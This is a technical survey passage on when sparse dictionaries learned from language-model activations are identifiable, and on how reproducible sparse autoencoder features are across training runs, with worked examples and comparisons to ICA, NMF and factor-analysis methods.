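Better inference cannot correct a dictionary with the wrong atoms. The dictionary has to be learned from the activations alone, and they may not contain enough information to determine it. A dictionary is identifiable when the data determine it up to the order, sign and scale of its atoms. Statisticians and signal processing researchers have proved identifiability under several sets of assumptions since the 1990s, and interpretability researchers have added their own theory since 2025.

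### Why reconstruction error is not enough

Take any invertible matrix R with as many rows and columns as there are atoms. Then

DZ = (DR)(R⁻¹Z),

so the dictionary DR, with codes R⁻¹Z, rebuilds the data exactly as well as D does.

Suppose the true atoms are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the data are two activations, (3, 0) and (0, 2), which each use one atom. Rotating both atoms by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and the codes become (2.12, −2.12) and (1.41, 1.41). The reconstruction is still perfect, so squared error can't distinguish the two dictionaries. A sparsity penalty can, because the rotation raises the number of nonzero entries in the codes from two to four and the sum of their absolute values from 5 to 7.07.

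Some choices of R are harmless because they only reorder the atoms, or rescale an atom and its strengths by reciprocal factors, which leaves the code just as sparse. SAEs usually remove most of this freedom by requiring atoms to have length 1 and strengths to be nonnegative.

A ReLU alone does not remove the rotational ambiguity. An SAE with twice as many atoms as dimensions can use any set of perpendicular axes and their opposites as its atoms. Because ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u, it reconstructs every activation perfectly, however the axes are rotated. Half of its atoms are active on a typical activation, so only a sparsity penalty or a TopK limit disfavors this solution.

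*From superposition to sparse codes* argues that, under assumptions about the data and the training task, a network trained for classification represents the variables behind its data up to an unknown linear map. Sparse coding then reduces this ambiguity to a reordering of the variables. The first step gives a reason to expect x = Dz, but it requires the map from variables to activations to be invertible. A linear map into fewer dimensions can be invertible when restricted to sparse codes, though not on all possible codes.

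### Independent sources and the Gaussian exception

ICA removes the rotations by assuming that the entries of the code, called sources, are statistically independent. This fails if the sources are Gaussian. Two independent Gaussian sources with mean 0 and variance 1 have a joint density proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotating the sources therefore leaves this density unchanged, and the rotated sources are still independent, so the original axes cannot be identified from any amount of data.

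For sources with density proportional to exp(−|z|), the joint density has diamond-shaped contours with corners on the axes, and a rotation moves the corners. Comon proved in 1994 that if at most one source is Gaussian, only the order and signs remain undetermined. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, retrace his argument, which rests on a theorem of Darmois. By that theorem, if two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that enters both sums must be Gaussian. A rotation that mixes two non-Gaussian sources therefore always leaves some dependence between the outputs.

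Sparse sources are non-Gaussian even if their nonzero values follow a Gaussian distribution, because a Gaussian variable is almost never exactly zero. ICA and sparse dictionary learning therefore exploit related properties of the data. However, Comon's theorem covers at most as many sources as dimensions, so it does not apply to superposition, where there are more sources than dimensions.

### Spark and uniqueness

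The spark of a dictionary D is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2k, no activation has two different codes with k or fewer active atoms. The difference between two such codes would have at most 2k nonzero entries, and D would map it to zero, so 2k or fewer atoms would be linearly dependent.

The red, green and blue atoms of the first section have spark 3, because any two are independent but all three sum to zero. Codes with one active atom are therefore unique, but codes with two are not, since red plus green equals blue at strength −1. In d dimensions the spark is at most d + 1, and a randomly drawn dictionary almost surely attains this maximum. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, a spark of d + 1 would make codes with up to 1,152 active atoms unique. The coherence condition of the previous section covered at most 26 active atoms,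 but it also guaranteed that pursuit would find the code, while the spark condition guarantees only that the code is unique.

So far D is known. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein extended the idea to unknown dictionaries in 2006, and Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, weakened the assumptions. The argument is geometric, and easiest to follow for k = 2:

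1. All activations built from the same two atoms lie in one plane through the origin.
2. Suppose a rival dictionary also explains every activation with two atoms. If each true plane contains enough activations, at least two independent ones must share a plane of the rival dictionary, so the two planes coincide.
3. The plane of d₁ and d₂ meets the plane of d₁ and d₃ only in the line through d₁. The rival planes meet in the same lines, so the rival atoms point along the true ones.

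The 2006 theorem required any alternative dictionary to satisfy the spark condition too, and its codes to be as varied as the true ones. Hillar and Sommer dropped both requirements. They showed that if the true dictionary has spark greater than 2k and the data are varied enough, any method that reconstructs the data exactly with k active atoms per sample has found the true dictionary.

Meeting the "varied enough" condition takes a very large number of samples. Every set of k atoms must occur, and the theorem for random codes requires k + 1 samples from each set. With 20 active atoms out of 16,384, that is about 10⁶⁷ activations, whereas Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion. Hillar and Sommer note that far fewer samples seem to suffice in experiments, and they leave the extension to noisy data open.

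Their motivation closely resembled the later idea of superposition. A brain region with many neurons may send its sparse activity to another region through far fewer fibres. Their theorem implies that the receiving region could recover the original sparse code by sparse coding the compressed signal, without knowing how it was compressed. They illustrated this with image patches passed through a random matrix. The learned atoms looked like noise, but correlating the codes with the original patches recovered the familiar oriented edges. Interpretability researchers interpret dictionary atoms in much the same way, by looking at the inputs that activate them.

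### From a unique answer to one that training can find

Even when the true dictionary is unique, a practical loss may have its minimum elsewhere. *Dictionary Identification* (Gribonval and Schnass, 2009) studied the L1 criterion, which chooses the dictionary whose codes reconstruct the data exactly with the smallest total absolute strength. It assumed that each code entry is nonzero independently with a fixed probability, and that the nonzero entries have Gaussian strengths. If D has exactly d atoms and its coherence is low enough, about d log d samples are enough to make the true dictionary a local minimum with high probability. Earlier theorems needed a number of samples that grows combinatorially.

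The true dictionary can be recovered even when some samples aren't sparse. In a two-dimensional test with 1,000 points, each atom was active with probability 0.7, so about half the points used both atoms. The true dictionary and its reordering were still the only minima. In higher dimensions, the theorem guarantees only that a descent method will find the true dictionary if it starts close enough.

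In 2012, Spielman, Wang and Wright studied noiseless data and dictionaries with as many atoms as dimensions. They proved that on the order of d log d samples are enough to determine such a dictionary in d dimensions, and gave a polynomial-time algorithm that exactly recovers it when the codes are sparse enough. Neither result covers the overcomplete dictionaries that SAEs learn.

### How many activations it takes

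Jung, Eldar and Görtz (2015), in *On the Minimax Risk of Dictionary Learning*, studied how accurately any method could recover the dictionary from noisy activations, however much computation it used. They assumed that every set of k atoms is equally likely to be active, that the strengths of the active atoms all have the same variance, and that the atoms in any small group are nearly perpendicular to one another.

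A rough calculation reproduces their bound. Among N activations, each atom is active in about Nk/m. Suppose we even know the true codes. Each of those activations then gives a noisy measurement of the atom's d coordinates, so the squared error for one atom is about

dσ² / (s² · Nk/m),

where σ² is the noise variance per coordinate and s² the variance of the strengths. The signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, is about ks²/(dσ²). Substituting it leaves m/(N · SNR) for one atom and m²/(N · SNR) for the whole dictionary. The bound has this form, with a smaller constant. To keep the total error fixed, the number of activations must therefore grow with the square of the number of atoms, and in inverse proportion to the SNR.

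The required number of samples grows with the square of m only when the total error is held fixed. Keeping the average error per atom fixed takes a number of samples proportional to m. For the largest dictionary of Bricken and colleagues, with 131,072 atoms and 8 billion activations, an SNR of 1 gives a total squared error of about 2, or less than 0.00002 per atom of length 1. If the assumptions held, there would be enough data to estimate a typical atom accurately. But the proof, like the calculation above, assumes that the true codes are known, so it leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is finding them.

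Guarantees that a method will work require many more samples or stricter assumptions. For overcomplete dictionaries with noise, Jung and colleagues cite a proof that on the order of m³d samples are enough to guarantee a local minimum near the true dictionary, where m is the number of atoms and d is the dimension. With 131,072 atoms in 512 dimensions, that is about 10¹⁸ samples. Clustering-based methods need only about m² log m samples, close to the lower bound, but their guarantee requires an incoherent dictionary and codes that use a vanishing fraction of the atoms.

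| Result | More atoms than dimensions? | Noise? | Samples | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) | Yes | No | (k + 1) for every set of k atoms | Unique among dictionaries that satisfy the spark condition |
| Hillar and Sommer | Yes | No | The same, for random codes | Unique among all dictionaries |
| Gribonval and Schnass | No | No | About d log d | True dictionary is a local minimum |
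| Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) | No | No | About d log d | Exact recovery |
| Jung and colleagues | Yes | Yes | At least about m²/SNR | Necessary for a small total error with any method |

Valentin and colleagues applied the lower bound to transformer activations and concluded that larger dictionaries need quadratically more data. They describe the bound as assuming Gaussian strengths, but Jung and colleagues need that assumption only for a separate bound at low SNR. The quadratic bound therefore applies more widely than Valentin and colleagues suggest.

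### Dead atoms and zero loss

The older theorems allow any code for each activation, or the best one for a given dictionary, whereas SAE codes must come from an encoder. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* that classical theory does not explain why SAEs and related methods fail in similar ways, and that existing SAE theory covers only encoders with W = Dᵀ. Their analysis also covers transcoders, which predict a network block's output from its input, and crosscoders, which reconstruct activations from several places in a network using one shared code.

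The theory assumes features so rare that, on average, at most one is active. The loss is then close to a sum of separate terms, one for each feature appearing alone. If we fix which atoms respond to which features, this loss is convex in the decoder for a fixed encoder, and in the encoder for a fixed decoder. The classical error ‖X − DZ‖² is also convex in D and Z separately, which is why K-SVD can alternate between them. The extension to learned encoders and the division into activation patterns are new.

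Tang and colleagues also show that the loss can reach zero even when no atom matches a true feature. Their basic loss measures only reconstruction and leaves sparsity to the activation function, so this is largely another case of the rotation ambiguity. The SAE with opposite pairs of atoms is one such solution. However, zero loss does imply recovery if only one atom may be active at a time, because that atom can reconstruct a feature that appears alone only by pointing in the feature's direction.

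Tang and colleagues also show how training can get trapped at a poor solution when some atoms are dead, meaning they never activate. Suppose there are two perpendicular features and two atoms. The first atom responds to both features and decodes each as (0.5, 0.5), for a total squared error of 1. The second never activates. Changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot lower the error, and a single atom could not do better, since reconstructing one feature perfectly would mean missing the other. Using the second atom could lower the error, but it receives no gradient because it is never active. Tang and colleagues prove that such traps exist for every achievable way of dividing the features among the atoms in which at least one atom responds to several features.

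Bricken and colleagues had already restarted dead atoms in directions that the SAE reconstructed badly. Tang and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, and found that it lowered the final loss. K-SVD used a closely similar method in 2006, replacing a little-used atom with the data point that the dictionary represented worst.

To test recovery, they generated 768-dimensional activations from 1,000 known features and trained SAEs with 16,000 atoms. TopK SAEs recovered 84.9% of the features with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. ReLU SAEs recovered none, and their average best cosine was 0.205, while 16,000 random directions would score about 0.15. The failure is probably due more to the setup than to ReLU SAEs themselves, since the Conjecture group had recovered almost a whole artificial dictionary with one in 2022. The score also compares encoder directions with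 the true features, and an encoder can measure a feature correctly without pointing in the same direction. Each feature was active 1% of the time, so about ten were active at once, well outside the range where the theory's approximation holds.

To reduce the ambiguity, Tang and colleagues propose feature anchoring, which ties some atoms to directions already known to be meaningful. It raised the TopK score to 87.6% on features that were not anchors. Anchoring relies on outside information, so it can only help where someone already knows part of the dictionary.

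### A 2006 theorem in a general framework

Squires and Ravikumar (April 2026) complain that SAE researchers rarely state which assumptions would make their features unique. They describe a model by the distribution of the codes and the map from codes to activations. If two models produce the same activations, some transformation of the codes connects them. That transformation must be compatible with the assumptions about both the codes and the map. The dictionary is identifiable if the only transformations that meet both requirements are harmless.

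In ICA, assuming only that the map is linear leaves the dictionary ambiguous up to any invertible matrix. Assuming independent sources with equal variances narrows these matrices to rotations and reflections, and adding non-Gaussianity leaves only reorderings and sign changes. For sparse codes, the transformation must turn every code with k active atoms into one with at most k. Only reordering and rescaling do this for all codes, which is the 2006 theorem of Aharon and colleagues for unlimited data. Squires and Ravikumar acknowledge that they are rederiving it. They add the general method and its extension to random maps, which can handle, for example, Gaussian noise of known covariance. The older uniqueness theorems don't cover such noise.

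They also point out that SAE training doesn't enforce the spark condition, and suggest checking whether the trained decoder meets it. Computing the spark exactly is NP-hard, but low coherence guarantees a high spark, so coherence can be checked instead. With the nearly parallel atoms that Valentin and colleagues found, that test would be unable to confirm the condition for more than one active atom.

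By the 2006 theorem, a dictionary that passed would be unique among dictionaries that also satisfy the spark condition. Hillar and Sommer's theorem removes that restriction, but the 2026 paper's main reference list includes only the 2006 theorem. Both theorems also require the dictionary to rebuild the data exactly, a requirement real SAEs would fail.

### Identifying eigenvalues instead of atoms

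In *Intrinsic Structure*, Dhor and Chen (2026) respond to the ambiguity by changing what they try to identify. They treat the layers of a transformer as steps in time and follow the activation at one token position from layer to layer. They choose a list of functions of the activation and fit a matrix A that approximates how one layer changes the values of those functions. This is a standard technique for nonlinear systems, based on the Koopman operator.

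The matrix R that made dictionaries ambiguous does not affect the eigenvalues of A, because a change of basis replaces A with RAR⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues. Dhor and Chen prove that, under their assumptions, the error in the estimated eigenvalues shrinks in proportion to 1/√M for M samples, and that no method can improve on that rate. On the language model Qwen3-8B-Base, they measured an exponent of −0.506 for M, close to the predicted −0.5. On the two smaller models they tested, the error shrank more slowly than predicted.

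The paper describes its theorem as the first known identifiability result for a basic object of mechanistic interpretability. That may be true for this object, but identifiability theorems for sparse dictionaries are much older. The paper contrasts its result with ICA, which needs independent sources and leaves signs and scales undetermined. It also objects that the SAE loss depends on only one layer and doesn't measure whether the next layer keeps its features within the span of the dictionary. That property matters for the paper's eigenvalues, but the classical theorems show that a sparse dictionary can be identifiable without it.

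Eigenvalues are also hard to interpret. Dhor and Chen tested the associated directions on a task in which a model must work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. The directions predicted the effect of removing parts of the activation better than random directions did, but worse than PCA. The eigenvalues also did not match between two copies of the same architecture trained from different random seeds. Dhor and Chen conclude that the objects that can be identified are not the ones that can be interpreted.

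### Absorption and splitting

The theorems for sparse dictionaries assume that features combine freely. Concepts in language often do not, because one concept may include another. Suppose a network represents dogs with a direction p and adds a perpendicular direction c for Border Collies. The activation for a Border Collie is then p + c, while the activation for any other dog is p alone.

| Dictionary | Code for a Border Collie | Active atoms | Total strength |
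|---|---|---|---|
| p and c | p at 1, c at 1 | 2 | 2 |
| p and (p + c)/√2 | (p + c)/√2 at 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every dog activation perfectly, but the second has sparser codes. Its "dog" atom is inactive on Border Collies because the more specific atom also represents "dog". Chanin and colleagues described this failure in 2024 and named it feature absorption. The second dictionary would need a negative strength to reconstruct an activation containing c without p, so such an activation would distinguish the two dictionaries. But none occurs, because every Border Collie is a dog. Hillar and Sommer's theorem requires every set of k atoms to occur, and Squires and Ravikumar's requires every set to have positive probability, so neither applies here.

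If every breed has its own atom, the general atom is no longer needed. This is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. Splitting also reflects a second broken assumption. The uniqueness theorems compare dictionaries of the same size, but nobody knows how many features a language model has. If a dictionary has more atoms than the model has features, the extra atoms can always represent frequent combinations of features.

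Tang and colleagues explain absorption differently. They prove that if one atom can respond to all the breeds, some breed can move to its own atom, and they connect both arrangements to traps in the loss. This shows that absorption is possible, but not why training would favour it. A better optimizer could escape a trap, but it would only find the dictionary in the second row more reliably, because that dictionary has a lower loss than the true one. The trap explanation fits dead atoms well, but fixing absorption probably requires changing the objective, as in the Matryoshka SAEs that did best on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's hierarchical data.

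### Rare features, noise and features that fill a plane

Jung and colleagues' lower bound assumes that all features are equally common, but a feature for a full stop is almost certainly more common than one for a small village. In the calculation above, the error for an atom is inversely proportional to how often it is active. With 131,072 atoms and 8 billion activations, a feature 100,000 times rarer than average would have a squared error of about 1.6, close to the squared distance of 2 between perpendicular atoms. A feature active once in a billion tokens would appear about eight times in the dataset. Unequal frequencies can therefore explain why an SAE misses rare features even when it has ample data for common ones, and no change to the encoder would fix that.

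Exact sparsity is harder to judge, because we can count the active atoms only in a learned dictionary, not the true one. The SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small and Claude 3 Sonnet used dozens or hundreds of atoms per token. That is a small fraction of the dictionary, as the classical theorems require, but far more than the single active feature that Tang and colleagues' approximation allows.

The Claude SAEs also left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. If all of that were noise, the SNR would be about 1.9, which would have little effect on the lower bound. But the bound assumes unstructured random noise, and an SAE's error may contain features that the dictionary has no atom for yet. The exact uniqueness theorems do not apply to data with either kind of error.

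The assumption that every feature is a single direction may also fail, as Tang and colleagues mention. Engels and colleagues found features in language models that need more than one dimension, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle. If the activations for such a feature spread evenly around a circle, rotating its pair of atoms within their plane changes neither the fit nor the average sparsity. The rotation ambiguity then returns within that plane, and only the plane is identifiable.

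## Whether two runs find the same dictionary

The true dictionary of a language model is unknown, so researchers cannot compare an SAE with it. They can train a second SAE from a different random start and check whether it finds the same atoms, but often many of them differ. Factor analysts, ICA researchers and biologists faced this problem long before SAEs and developed ways to measure and use agreement between runs.

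### Why the starting point matters

The lasso is convex only while the dictionary is fixed. When the atoms are learned too, the starting point can change the result. Suppose the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstruct some data perfectly. Swapping the atoms, along with their strengths, gives another perfect solution. If the loss were convex, the average of the two solutions would also be perfect. But that average has two copies of the atom (0.5, 0.5), which can only reconstruct points on one line.

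Swapping atoms is harmless, but a non-convex loss can also have minima with different sets of atoms. Training may stop at a poor solution, such as the dead-atom traps that Tang and colleagues describe, or there may be several equally good ones. *Rank Suggestion in Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2024) notes that NMF typically has many equally good solutions and is very sensitive to its starting point. For example, the data points (2, 1) and (1, 2) are exact nonnegative combinations of the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the two points could also serve as the atoms themselves. In text analysis, the same documents and settings can therefore give different topics on each run, as Belford, Mac Namee and Greene describe in *Stability of Topic Modeling via Matrix Factorization* (2017).

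### How older fields compared runs

Psychologists needed to know whether factor analyses of different samples had found the same factors. In 1951, Tucker proposed the congruence coefficient, which for two factors x and y is

φ = Σ xᵢyᵢ / √(Σ xᵢ² · Σ yᵢ²).

Tucker's congruence coefficient is the cosine between two factors' loading vectors. Lorenzo-Seva and ten Berge suggested in 2006 that values from 0.85 to 0.94 indicate fair similarity, and that two factors can be considered equal if the value is above 0.95.

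ICA researchers wanted one number for a whole dictionary. Amari, Cichocki and Yang (1996) used the matrix P = B⁻¹A, which expresses the atoms of A in terms of those of B. If the two dictionaries differ only in the order, sign and scale of their atoms, P has one nonzero entry in each row and column. The Amari distance measures the departure from this pattern:

Σᵢ (Σⱼ |Pᵢⱼ| / maxₖ |Pᵢₖ| − 1) + Σⱼ (Σᵢ |Pᵢⱼ| / maxₖ |Pₖⱼ| − 1)

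It requires B to have an inverse, which rules out overcomplete dictionaries.

ICASSO, which Himberg and Hyvärinen introduced in 2003, scores individual components by running ICA many times, from different starts or on resampled data, and clustering the components from all the runs by their absolute correlation. A tight, well-separated cluster indicates a component that most runs found, and ICASSO keeps one component to represent the cluster.

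Biologists used agreement between runs to choose the number of atoms. Brunet, Tamayo and colleagues (2004), in *Metagenes and molecular pattern discovery using matrix factorization*, applied NMF to the activity of thousands of genes in tumour samples. Their procedure, consensus NMF, works as follows:

1. Choose a number of atoms k and run NMF from a random start.
2. Assign each sample to the atom with the largest strength in its code.
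3. Build a connectivity matrix, whose entry for two samples is 1 if they have the same atom and 0 otherwise.
4. Repeat from new random starts, typically 20 to 100 times, and average the matrices. Each entry of this consensus matrix is the fraction of runs that put the two samples together.
5. Cluster the samples hierarchically, using 1 minus the consensus entry as the distance between them. Then correlate these distances with the distances at which the clustering merges each pair. This cophenetic correlation is 1 if every consensus entry is 0 or 1, and lower if the runs disagree.
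6. Repeat for other values of k, and choose one where the correlation begins to fall.

Brunet and colleagues first built a consensus matrix for a self-organizing map, a different clustering method, on 38 leukaemia samples. With two clusters, about 70% of runs separated myeloid from lymphoid leukaemia, and the rest separated B-cell lymphoid leukaemia from everything else. T-cell samples were therefore grouped with B-cell samples in about 70% of runs and with myeloid samples in about 30%, giving consensus values of about 0.7 and 0.3. NMF with k = 2 separated myeloid from lymphoid leukaemia on every run.

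Consensus NMF avoids matching atoms between runs because it only compares which samples are grouped together. But it uses only the largest entry in each code. *Non-Negative Matrix Factorization for the Analysis of Complex Gene Expression Data* (2008) objects that two overlapping atoms might produce four groups of samples, so the score tests the grouping rather than the number of atoms. This would be a serious problem for SAEs, which combine dozens of atoms per token.

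*Stability-driven nonnegative matrix factorization to interpret spatial gene expression*, published in 2016, compares the atoms themselves. *Unsupervised pattern identification in spatial gene expression atlas reveals mouse brain regions* (Cahill, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies this method, staNMF, to maps of 4,345 genes in the mouse brain, with 100 runs for each dictionary size k from 8 to 30. Instability, on a scale from 0 to 1, was lowest at k = 11 (0.02) and rose to 0.14 by k = 30. Over the same range, the reconstruction's correlation with the original maps rose from 0.62 to 0.69, so choosing k by reconstruction would have given a less reproducible dictionary.

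Stability selection, due to Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2010), goes further and bounds the number of errors. It runs a method such as the lasso on many random halves of the data, and keeps the variables selected in at least a fraction π of the runs. If there are p candidate variables and each run selects q of them on average, the expected number of false selections is at most

q² / ((2π − 1)p).

With p = 1,000, q = 20 and π = 0.9, the bound is 0.5. It assumes that the method does no worse than random guessing and that all the irrelevant variables are equally likely to be selected. It also relies on a fixed list of variables, which makes it clear whether two runs have selected the same one. SAE atoms have no fixed identity across runs, and none of the SAE measures below has a comparable bound.

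### Measuring agreement between SAEs

Mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS) dates from the Conjecture group's 2022 post. For dictionaries A and B with m atoms each, it is

MMCS(A → B) = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, bⱼ).

Each atom of A looks for its nearest neighbour in B, and several atoms may choose the same one. One-to-one matching forbids this, and takes the highest average cosine over all ways of pairing the atoms:

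(1/m) max Σᵢ cos(aᵢ, b_π(i)), over all permutations π.

The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying every permutation, although its cost grows with the cube of m.

For example, let A contain a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.8, 0.6), and let B contain b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1). The cosines are:

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Both atoms of A have b₁ as their nearest neighbour, so MMCS(A → B) is (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9. The best one-to-one matching pairs a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂ and scores (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8, while the other pairing scores 0.4. MMCS also depends on the direction of comparison, since MMCS(B → A) is 0.8.

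| Measure | Value here | Closest older counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| MMCS, from A to B | 0.9 | One half of staNMF's Amari-type error |
| MMCS, from B to A | 0.8 | The other half |
| Average cosine after one-to-one matching | 0.8 | The mean correlation coefficient of ICA; staNMF with Hungarian matching |
| Share of matched pairs with a cosine of at least 0.7 | 50% | Tucker's coefficient with a cut-off |

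The Amari-type error in staNMF is 1 minus the average of the two nearest-neighbour scores, computed with correlations instead of cosines. With cosines, the error here would be 0.15. The original Amari distance is 1.55, or 0.39 after dividing by its maximum of 4.

MMCS can be high even when a whole part of B has no match in A. If both atoms of A were almost equal to (1, 0), MMCS(A → B) would be close to 1 even though nothing in A resembled b₂. This rarely seems to matter in practice. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that one-to-one matching paired the vast majority of atoms with their nearest neighbours.

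*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability researchers should prioritize consistency between runs. It uses one-to-one matching with absolute cosines, calls the result the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), and credits the underlying measure to ICA. The absolute value makes sense in ICA, where signs are arbitrary. It is less suitable for SAEs, whose strengths are usually nonnegative, because it counts two opposite atoms as a perfect match.

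These scores should be compared with the score two random dictionaries would get. That chance level is about 0.15 for the 16,000 atoms in 768 dimensions discussed in the previous section, but it is much higher in small experiments. In one test, Song and colleagues generated data from 16 known atoms in 8 dimensions. TopK SAEs matched the true dictionary with a score of 0.97, while standard SAEs (ReLU with an L1 penalty) scored 0.63. Two random dictionaries of this size would score about 0.6, so the standard SAEs had learned almost nothing about the true atoms.

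An offset in the activations can also raise the scores, because cosines measure angles from the origin. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, clustered activations from Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Subtracting the mean activation reduced the average cosine between cluster centres from 0.36 to 0.002. Atoms close to the mean can therefore look similar even when they represent different things.

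### How much two SAEs have in common

Paulo and Belrose, who first circulated their results in January 2025, trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 atoms on 8 billion tokens of activations from Pythia-160M. The SAEs saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random initialization. Paulo and Belrose matched atoms between SAEs twice, once by encoder directions and once by decoder directions. They counted an atom as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two SAEs shared 42% of their atoms. For SAEs with about 131,000 atoms trained on Llama 3.1 8B, the share was 30%.

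Paulo and Belrose found that training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of atoms unique to one run. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the atoms in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. The overlap between runs fell when they used larger dictionaries or allowed more active atoms, and rose when they trained longer.

Many of the unshared atoms were nevertheless easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given this description was about 87% accurate at predicting whether the atom was active on a test example. The atom's matched partner in the other SAE responded to short fragments of words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10.

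Song and colleagues report much higher agreement. They trained seven types of SAE on Pythia-160M, each with 16,384 atoms, 500 million tokens and three random starts. On Gemma-2-2B, they used 65,536 atoms and two random starts.

| SAE type | PW-MCC, Pythia-160M | PW-MCC, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
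| Standard (L1) | 0.47 | 0.57 |

These scores come from the settings with the highest PW-MCC in each sweep, so they show what is attainable more than what a typical SAE achieves. They are also not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's percentages. Weak matches count partially toward an average cosine, so an average of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of atoms recur.

Common atoms were more reproducible than rare ones. In the TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, the average cosine between partners rose from 0.51 for the rarest group of atoms to 0.96 for the most frequent. We would expect this if the data determine frequent features more precisely, as in the previous section's sample-size calculation. Paulo and Belrose found a less regular pattern. Atoms that recurred in all nine SAEs tended to be very active and atoms found only once tended to be rare, but many unmatched atoms were more active than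 the average recurring one.

Song and colleagues also checked whether atoms with similar directions have similar meanings. A language model rated how similar the explanations of paired atoms were, from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7.

They explain the consistency of TopK SAEs across runs with an identifiability theorem for exactly k-sparse codes. The number of activations their version of the theorem requires is k times the square of the number of possible sets of k atoms, which is about 10¹³³ for 16,384 atoms and k = 20. The theorem can therefore hardly explain why SAEs trained on 500 million tokens learn similar dictionaries.

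### Whether TopK is more or less stable than L1

The two papers disagree about which kind of SAE is more reproducible. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between SAEs trained with an L1 penalty than between TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Song and colleagues found the reverse on both of their models. Their paper partly obscures the conflict by attributing the 30% overlap on Llama to standard SAEs, when those SAEs were TopK.

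Paulo and Belrose suggest that TopK is less stable because it is discontinuous, so a tiny change in the encoder can replace one active atom with another. This may make an already non-convex loss harder to optimize. The explanation would account for their result, but not for the opposite finding that TopK is more stable.

Dead atoms could explain the opposite result. A dead atom may stay near its random starting direction and so match nothing in another run. Song and colleagues' standard SAEs had many more dead atoms than their TopK SAEs. If half the atoms in a standard SAE were dead and matched at the chance level of 0.15, while the others agreed as well as the TopK atoms did, the PW-MCC would be about 0.48, close to the reported 0.47. The paper doesn't give the number of dead atoms, so this shows only that the effect could be large enough. Brzozowski and Chung report that Paulo and Belrose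 raised dead atoms as a partial explanation during the public discussion of their own paper.

The comparisons also differed in model, amount of training and measure. Song and colleagues chose each type's settings by PW-MCC rather than matching the two types on sparsity. On Pythia-160M, the best TopK and standard settings were both the sparsest they tried, so either type might have scored higher at even sparser settings. A fair test would train both types on the same activations at the same sparsity, and report agreement among live atoms separately from the number of dead ones. Neither ranking is safe to generalize until someone runs such a test.

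### Aligning the encoder with the decoder

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) tries to improve agreement between runs by linking each encoder row to its atom. In trained SAEs, the paper reports that the inner product between an atom and its encoder row was near 1 for many atoms and near 0 for many others. Atoms with a higher inner product were more likely to reappear in a second, larger SAE (correlation 0.65) and were somewhat easier to interpret (correlation 0.32).

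Their method fixes every inner product at 1. If u is an atom and z is a freely trained vector, the encoder row becomes

v = z + ((1 − u·z) / ‖u‖²) u.

For u = (1, 0) and z = (0.4, 0.7), this gives v = (1, 0.7), which has inner product 1 with u. Adding one unit of an atom to the input then raises that atom's entry in the code by exactly one unit, before the bias and the ReLU. O'Neill and colleagues derived the same condition as a requirement for exact recovery. They also derived a second requirement, that an atom must not affect the other entries, which aligned training does not enforce.

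For TopK SAEs with about 65,000 atoms on Gemma-2-2B, aligned training gave higher nearest-neighbour agreement than ordinary training. The difference appeared early in training and persisted. Aligned training also improved reconstruction and almost eliminated dead atoms. In standard SAEs with 4,096 atoms, about 20% of the atoms were dead.

Brzozowski and Chung attribute the better agreement to removing a rotational freedom between encoder and decoder. That explanation is doubtful because the constraint fixes only one number per encoder row, out of 2,304 for Gemma-2-2B, and doesn't restrict the atoms. It also doesn't remove the rotation ambiguity described in the previous section. In an SAE made of perpendicular axes and their opposites, each encoder row equals its atom, so their inner product is 1 and the constraint holds however the axes are rotated. A simpler possible explanation is that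 there are fewer dead atoms, so fewer atoms lack a counterpart in the other run. The published curves average over all atoms, so we can't tell from them whether the live atoms also agree more.

### What agreement is evidence for

Agreement between two runs is informative only if they could have disagreed. Brzozowski and Chung therefore distinguish stability, where two runs agree at the end, from stabilization, where runs from different starts move towards the same solution. They argue that archetypal SAEs showed only stability, because the runs started from identical dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found a similar problem in a study that matched features between layers of Gemma 2 models using a public collection of SAEs, all of which had the same random seed.

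Runs with different initializations still share a loss function, an encoder design and a dataset, and any of these can lead them all to the same wrong dictionary. In the dog example from the previous section, a dictionary with an absorbed "dog" atom has a lower loss than the true one, so better training would make runs agree more often, but on the wrong atoms. PCA is a clearer case, because repeated runs on the same data give essentially the same atoms even though PCA cannot represent superposition.

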